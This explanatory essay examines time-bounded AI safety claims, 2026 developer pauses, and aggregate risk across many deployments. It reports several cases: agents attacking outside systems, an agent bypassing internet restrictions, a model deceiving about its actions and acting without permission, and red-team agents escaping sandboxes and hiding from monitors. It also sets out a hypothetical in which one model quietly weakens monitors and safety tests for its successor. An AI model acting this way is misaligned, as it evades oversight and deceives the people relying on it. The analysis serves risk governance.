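When a model becomes cheaper to use, an attacker can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, each attempt costs $10, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. He can afford 100 attempts, which give him a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the price halves during the validity window, he can afford 200 attempts and his chance rises to 87%, although the model is no more capable. A test record should therefore state how much the testers spent and how many attempts they made.

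New knowledge about attacks can invalidate a sandbox's test results even if the sandbox hasn't changed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's testing agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security flaw, but they didn't release a new version then. A competent engineer could have inspected a system containing Brotli in the spring and found no reason to object to it.

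A stronger rival model may lower an older model's marginal risk, but criminals can also use it to look for jailbreaks in the older model or flaws in the software around it. When renewing a safety claim that relies on safeguards, a developer should therefore test those safeguards against attacks that use the strongest models then available, rather than only repeating last year's attacks.

### How much can change in six months

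METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 for frontier models. Later estimates show slower growth, with AISI putting the doubling time at 4.2 months, using METR's measure at an 80% success rate, and Anthropic putting it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

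If growth continues at a steady rate, the longest tasks that frontier models can manage grow over a window by a factor of

2^(window / doubling time)

If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, over a six-month window. For example, the limit would go from five-hour tasks at the start of the window to 14-hour tasks at the end.

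| Window | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |

The last column uses METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so it is becoming hard to tell which column applies. A model's ability to finish long tasks also isn't a direct measure of danger.

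The calculation limits how far a developer can extend a claim about a newly tested model to its successors. To make one claim cover every model it releases in the next six months, the developer needs evidence that a model able to handle tasks nearly three times as long would still be safe. With evidence for only a twofold increase, it would have to end the claim after four months or exclude new models from it.

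A model already on the market doesn't improve by the full 2.8 times in six months that newer models do, because part of that gain comes from new training. The developer can reasonably renew a claim about the older model's abilities by repeating the tests with current scaffolds. Claims about its safeguards may go out of date faster, since people can use newer models to attack it.

Frequent releases also make some triggers impractical. Suppose a different model takes the lead every seven weeks. A developer whose six-month claim has the trigger "a rival releases a stronger model" would then have to reopen it three times before it expired. After three reviews that changed nothing, staff might stop taking the trigger seriously. A better trigger would be a rival offering a specific ability, such as taking over a company's network without help, to people the developer has turned away.

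### The August pause

A trigger is useful only if the developer responds to it, and in 2026 there were several chances to see whether developers would. Right after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume.

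On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned frontier run while it tried smaller runs and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI gave two reasons. One was the attack, which nobody had planned for. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level, a threshold set in advance. SiliconANGLE reports that under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help.

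The attack probably had more influence on the decision, because OpenAI began stopping work immediately afterwards and only determined on 7 August that Astra might reach the threshold. At least part of OpenAI's response to the threshold was also new. It then decided to monitor all of Astra's tool use, and later said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The threshold helped OpenAI recognise the risk, but OpenAI was still working out how to respond.

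OpenAI's new safety monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers, and that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down.

### The September halt

OpenAI's next pause is the clearest case of a developer acting on a failed assumption in a bounded claim. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, but monitoring did detect the access.

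OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would never resume training the model involved. It then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again.

An unplanned event had therefore shown a written assumption to be false. But OpenAI chose the wider pause afterwards, so its safety case apparently hadn't specified how much work should stop. Even the single run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI had announced in August was a default written into a procedure, but it did not ensure a quick stop.

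OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. The 11 days in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* start from the incident. The wider pause began later, so it may have been shorter.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its repaired environment. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether they found one that took more effort.

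OpenAI explained all this in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

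### A model that did badly in its tests

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

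OpenAI made this decision after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, before any customer had the model and without an incident forcing it. This is the best example from 2026 of tests preventing a release, although Jain's account doesn't establish whether the model missed a preset pass mark or managers judged the results case by case.

The decision was also fairly easy commercially. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and hoped to build later models from the same base. The harder test would be a model that customers like but that fails only on a rare catastrophic risk.

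### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, OpenAI published initial guidelines for documenting the safety of reinforcement learning runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Days earlier, it had written about what "our safety case" assumed, so it was evidently already using the term for something less complete.

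According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants developers to check training data for tasks that reward cheating and to attack their sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels that would block further progress. They should also store the agents' records where nobody can alter them, and make serious alerts automatically pause the run and call a member of staff.

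As thezvi describes them, the guidelines would also require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve the run, with dissents recorded in writing and public disclosure afterwards. Someone would have to make the case before the run, which is clearly better than waiting for an escape. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could go through all these steps and then go to staff or customers under different rules.

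The commentator thezvi thinks full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempted escape as an incident even if the barriers stopped it. This would make the trigger more sensitive, because the developer would also learn from failed attempts. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that approval didn't depend on one level of management.

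Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes training must happen and tries to minimise incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Weak evidence would then rule out training, whereas under OpenAI's approach it leads to more safeguards.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

METR found that early safety policies called for halting development if a company's safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

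Competition was the reason for this change, and no trigger or incident forced it. If a careful developer stops while a less careful rival continues, the pause may mainly help the rival, and the same dangerous abilities may still arrive with weaker protection.

A race is most dangerous when it is close, and in a close race no company has a significant lead. Three companies with this rule could all be free to continue despite inadequate safeguards. Anthropic is also the first to judge the size of its own lead.

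*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, makes the related criticism that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, losing the lead is a weaker reason to keep going than the February rule suggests.

Later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted the next generation to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it could yet achieve. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, continued smaller research projects, and said it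 would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

The delay is evidence that a company can pause without a binding promise or a disaster. But the February change is still not harmless. Under an unconditional pledge, outsiders could have told Anthropic that it was obliged to stop. Instead, Anthropic chose to stop in November, and it will also decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start again. Anthropic also became a public company 11 days before the announcement, and its shareholders may be less patient with the next delay.

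### What a credible expiry rule needs

All these pauses began and ended when the developer decided. A rule for the 200 firms using the invented coding agent could work differently:

> Access closes at midnight on 30 June 2027 unless an independent reviewer has accepted tests finished after 1 May. The tests must use the best available scaffold and a stated budget. The reviewer can close access earlier if a listed event occurs. The developer will publish every test result, serious alert, stop and restart within seven days, removing only details that would help an attacker.

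Here, access closes by default. To make this credible, the developer should have software close it and should rehearse the closure, because September's automatic stop failed when OpenAI needed it. The closure should also be tolerable, or the reviewer will hesitate to let it happen. In August, OpenAI resumed work in stages, prioritizing safety research. The 200 firms could similarly use an older model, or one that suggests code without running it, while the developer repeats the tests.

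A reviewer has to be able to refuse approval. METR and Redwood could report weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI had already restarted training. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. It could write common rules, but it would have to refuse approval to the companies that founded it. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed auditors test models and a regulator can ban a release. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, though thezvi thinks the attorney general is conflating several problems.

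Enforcing the same rules on all developers would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Anews reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for shared standards.

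One of their proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that improvements made after initial training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured during that training. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore miss the gains that Davidson and colleagues studied. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

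A published record would let outsiders check whether the reviewer ever uses her power. It should include the harness and budget for each test, the pass mark set beforehand, the time between each alert and the stop, the reasons for every restart, and the renewals she refused. If she approved 20 renewals in a row, readers could judge from the scores whether the developer had met the standard each time or she had lowered it to keep the firms online.

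## Risks that no single bounded claim covers

A reviewer could judge each of 20 renewals of a safety claim correctly and still accept more total risk than she would have accepted in a single decision. Reviewers normally examine one claim at a time, so nobody has to ask how many similar deployments are running, whether they share a weakness, or what someone could do by using several of them together.

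### Fifty small risks

Suppose developers run 50 deployments, each with a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm during its six-month window. If the deployments are independent, the chance that at least one causes severe harm is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

A board that would accept a 0.1% chance of severe harm under one claim might well refuse a 4.9% chance across 50 claims. If the developers renewed all 50 claims every six months for five years, they would make 500 claims, and the chance of at least one severe harm would reach 39%.

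Many deployments use the same model, monitoring software or cloud provider, so their risks often aren't independent. The table keeps each deployment's risk at 0.1% and varies only the share from a cause that would affect all 50 at once.

| Source of each deployment's risk | At least one severe harm | All 50 cause harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own causes | 4.9% | Practically 0% | 0.05 |
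| Half its own, half shared | 2.5% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| One shared cause | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 |

When failures depend on one another, a harmful event is less likely but much larger. If one of 50 hospitals loses its records, the other 49 can help it, but they can't if all 50 lose their records on the same day.

The developers' estimates can also share an error. Suppose they use the same test method to estimate a 0.1% risk of severe harm for each of 50 deployments, but there is a 10% chance that the method is flawed and each deployment's true risk is 1%. If the deployments otherwise fail independently, the chance of at least one severe harm is 8.3%. Fifty reviewers who each trusted the method would all miss the flaw.

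Aviation regulators limit risk per unit of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Multiplying that limit by the hours a fleet flies gives the total risk allowed for the fleet. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and these thresholds can't be added up to give a total risk.

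Adding up marginal risks, which many developers measure, can also understate the total risk. Suppose two companies sell equally good hacking models, criminals need only one of them, and together the models add $300 million a year in damage. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent almost none of this damage, because criminals would use the other. The two marginal risks therefore add up to nearly zero. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" problem, in which developers keep comparing new models with a shifting baseline while the total risk rises unnoticed.

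### Between misuse and misalignment

Developers usually assess misuse and misalignment separately. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the version of Google DeepMind's framework the reviewers examined did not cover combinations of the two.

In a hypothetical case, an employee at a vetted firm wants to steal customer data with a coding agent. The misuse assessment assumed that the agent would keep honest logs, which would expose him. The misalignment assessment assumed that users would report an agent that behaved strangely. Both assessments could be right about the cases they covered. But if the agent hides its actions and the employee wants them hidden, the logs are false and nobody reports anything.

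A simple mistake, like the one behind the CrowdStrike outage, can fall outside both categories. Google DeepMind had listed both mistakes and risks from interacting agents in other work, but its framework did not cover them.

A developer can close some of these gaps by using broader categories. Brundage and colleagues propose four for company audits: misuse, unintended behaviour (including accidents), information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. They checked these against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and the only incidents that didn't fit involved no frontier AI or did no very significant harm. This check is useful, but it can't reveal a missing category for a harm that hasn't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately leave out structural risks, such as an economy so reliant on AI that power cuts do more damage. The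 *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that setting thresholds is especially hard for risks with wide societal impacts.

Assessors may have the right risk categories but not consider them together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that risk models can capture interactions between several capabilities. The same approach could include a hostile user and a deceptive model in one scenario, if the assessor thinks to combine them.

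### A model that weakens its successor's safeguards

Some risks begin in one validity window and cause harm in another. The external reviewers call these "precursor pathways". Suppose a developer's staff use model A to maintain their safety software. Model A slightly changes a monitor so that the monitor skips certain files, and slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test. Nothing harmful happens during A's window, so the claim about A remains true. Months later, the developer runs the loosened test on model B and relies on the weakened monitor, so the claim about B follows from evidence that is wrong.

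If an earlier model slightly weakens the monitoring, many more attacks can succeed. In the hypothetical control case by Balesni and colleagues, the monitoring missed 1% of attacks, and about 0.75% of attacks succeeded overall. If an earlier model had weakened the monitoring so that it missed 4%, about 2.2% would succeed, which is about three times as many.

The reviewers also describe two similar routes. A model that maintains cloud infrastructure could add an exception to the logging rules, creating a gap that its successor exploits. A model used in robotics research could set limits on force 5–10% above the validated range. The reviewers rated the plausibility of all three routes as low to moderate, but thought it was rising. They also thought a model would generally need little stealth, because it could produce more code than people can reliably check.

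Even if Model A is not misaligned, staff may give it more work and check it less as it proves reliable, until they no longer understand their own safety software well enough to notice a fault. The reviewers call this "highly plausible" without robust oversight. This scenario is more convincing than one involving misalignment because it requires no hidden goals and because similar drift has occurred in industries with decades of experience managing danger.

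An expiry date doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can renew a claim using the same faulty test. The developer also needs to check the safeguards in ways that model A couldn't influence. For example, it could keep a copy of the test software from before model A had access to it, run both versions on model B and investigate any difference. It could also stage known attacks to see whether the monitor still catches them.

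### Several models, several companies

An attacker may use one company's model to study a target's software, another's to write a convincing email and an open-weight model for the steps the first two would refuse. Each hosted model's developer sees only part of the attack. A developer can look for linked accounts on its own service, but it normally can't see what the same person does elsewhere.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that agents which are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a forbidden goal *f* requires two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂. If R(A) is everything an agent can reach by starting with the capabilities in A, then

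R({u₁}) = {u₁}

R({u₂}) = {u₂}

R({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither capability alone leads to *f*, so a reviewer who examines each agent separately will approve both. Spera says the underlying mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades. Software engineers call a related problem feature interaction, as *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) explains.

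Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Those records came from public benchmarks of ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often attackers split their work. Spera's company sells AI products, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods for finding unsafe combinations.

Groups of agents can also go wrong without an attacker, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes cascades in which agents adopt an early judgement whether or not it is correct.

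Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. Their main argument concerns single agents. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, a checker has to determine whether the harmless program will finish, and no algorithm can do this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a computer could in principle find the answer, but doing so may take impractically long. The argument rules out a universal safety checker, though engineers may still be able to prove that a particular simple agent is safe.

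Some developers accept that their own precautions are not enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind saying that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### A shared risk budget

One remedy is to limit the total risk across deployments, which a developer could do by giving each deployment a share of that limit. *CENTRY* (2026) uses this approach within a single AI system, where it limits the system's total risk and divides that limit among the data, hardware and model.

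If a developer will accept a 1% chance of severe harm across 50 deployments, it can allow each one a 0.02% chance. The chance that at least one causes harm is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total stays within 1% whether or not their failures are linked. But dividing the risk this way doesn't limit how many deployments could fail together. It also leaves out harm that arises only when someone combines two deployments, because neither deployment's figure includes it.

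Smaller shares also require more evidence. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer would need about 150 million clean tests to show that the chance of a catastrophe over 10,000 tasks is at most 0.02%, five times as many as for 0.1%. In practice, developers would have to rely on arguments and estimates, and each product team would have a reason to underestimate its risk.

A cap on total harm has to be based on the number of failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) instead proposes a failure budget for each use of a model, based on failures per thousand requests and weighted by severity. That is a sensible way to measure quality, but a service with 400 failures in a million requests would use the same share of its budget as one with 40 equally serious failures in 100,000, despite having ten times as many failures.

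A budget shared among companies would need someone to set it and divide it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers a partial template based on banking rules. Regulators would designate some AI companies as systemically important and set safety requirements according to each company's whole footprint. One measure multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, each relative to the highest in the industry. If every company's reach doubled, the reach scores would stay the same.

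Mehta would also tighten requirements when capabilities rise quickly across the industry. The proposal would start as a voluntary pilot covering only companies' internal use of models. Some of its constants are placeholders, and none of the American agencies Mehta suggests has a mandate to enforce it.

### Reviewing the company and linking the claims

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. Otherwise an auditor may approve the best-known product and miss an internal tool with much wider permissions, a mistake they call "portfolio blindness". Auditors would also examine how the company uses its computing hardware, which could reveal an undeclared deployment.

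Brundage and colleagues call for research on an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine this evidence. Such a case is probably the best remedy for precursor pathways, because the same auditors could examine both models and the safety software. But the higher assurance levels that would support firm conclusions about a whole company aren't feasible yet. An auditor at one company also still can't see an attack that continues at another.

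Linking safety cases would need less access. Each case would list the other cases, shared software and test methods it relies on, and a failure in one of these would reopen every case that depends on it. For example, the case for model B would list every change model A had made to the monitor. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list an AI system's dependencies, so developers would have to agree on one first. The links would cover only dependencies that somebody had noticed.

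Companies could coordinate through a clearing house. Mehta points out that a jailbreak found at one company may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Under the proposal, a government body would collect reports of such jailbreaks and pass them to specialists who had agreed in advance how to respond. Companies would have to trust that body with details of their weaknesses.

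### The same gap without bounds

Supporters of bounded claims can reply that an unqualified claim doesn't cover these risks either. If fifty developers each call their model safe, they still haven't said how many failures to expect in total, whether their models share a weakness, or what an attacker could do with two of them. No developer could support the claim that its model is safe in combination with every other model, though someone could read "safe" that way.

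Bounded claims are at least easier to combine than general assurances of safety, which can't be added up. A regulator can add up 50 risks of 0.1%. She can also see that two claims rely on the same monitor, if the developers have named it.

Bounded claims create a new way for a developer to get around a risk limit, which is to split up a deployment. A developer that can't get approval for a deployment with a 1% risk could divide it into ten deployments with a risk of about 0.1% each and have them approved separately. The total risk across deployments therefore needs a limit too.

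### Measuring total exposure

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues offer a way to calculate that total. For each type of attack, they estimate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the remaining harm across types of attack, and adjust the total for how widely the model is available. For a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate that keeping the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. They chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. Better inputs would include how often identity checks accept impostors, how often attackers evade monitoring, and how many accounts criminals take over.

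A single company can't supply the number of attempts, because an attacker who tries three companies' models would appear in three sets of records. To estimate total exposure, a regulator would need the following from every major developer:

- each claim in force, with its end date, estimated risk and exclusions;
- the number of users, tasks and running agents under each claim;
- the models, monitors, suppliers and test methods that several claims share;
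- changes that AI models have made to safety tests, monitors and logs;
- incidents and near misses, including those that involved another company's model;
- enough information about banned users to recognise the same person at two companies.

Open-weight models would leave a gap in these records.

Companies could learn about split attacks sooner by staging some. A red team would simulate a harmless cyberattack using one company's model, then repeat it with the steps divided among three companies. If the companies detected 60% of the undivided attacks but only 10% of the divided ones, each company's own detection rate would overstate its protection against an attacker with an account at all three. The companies could then repeat the divided attacks while sharing their alerts, to measure how much a clearing house would improve detection.
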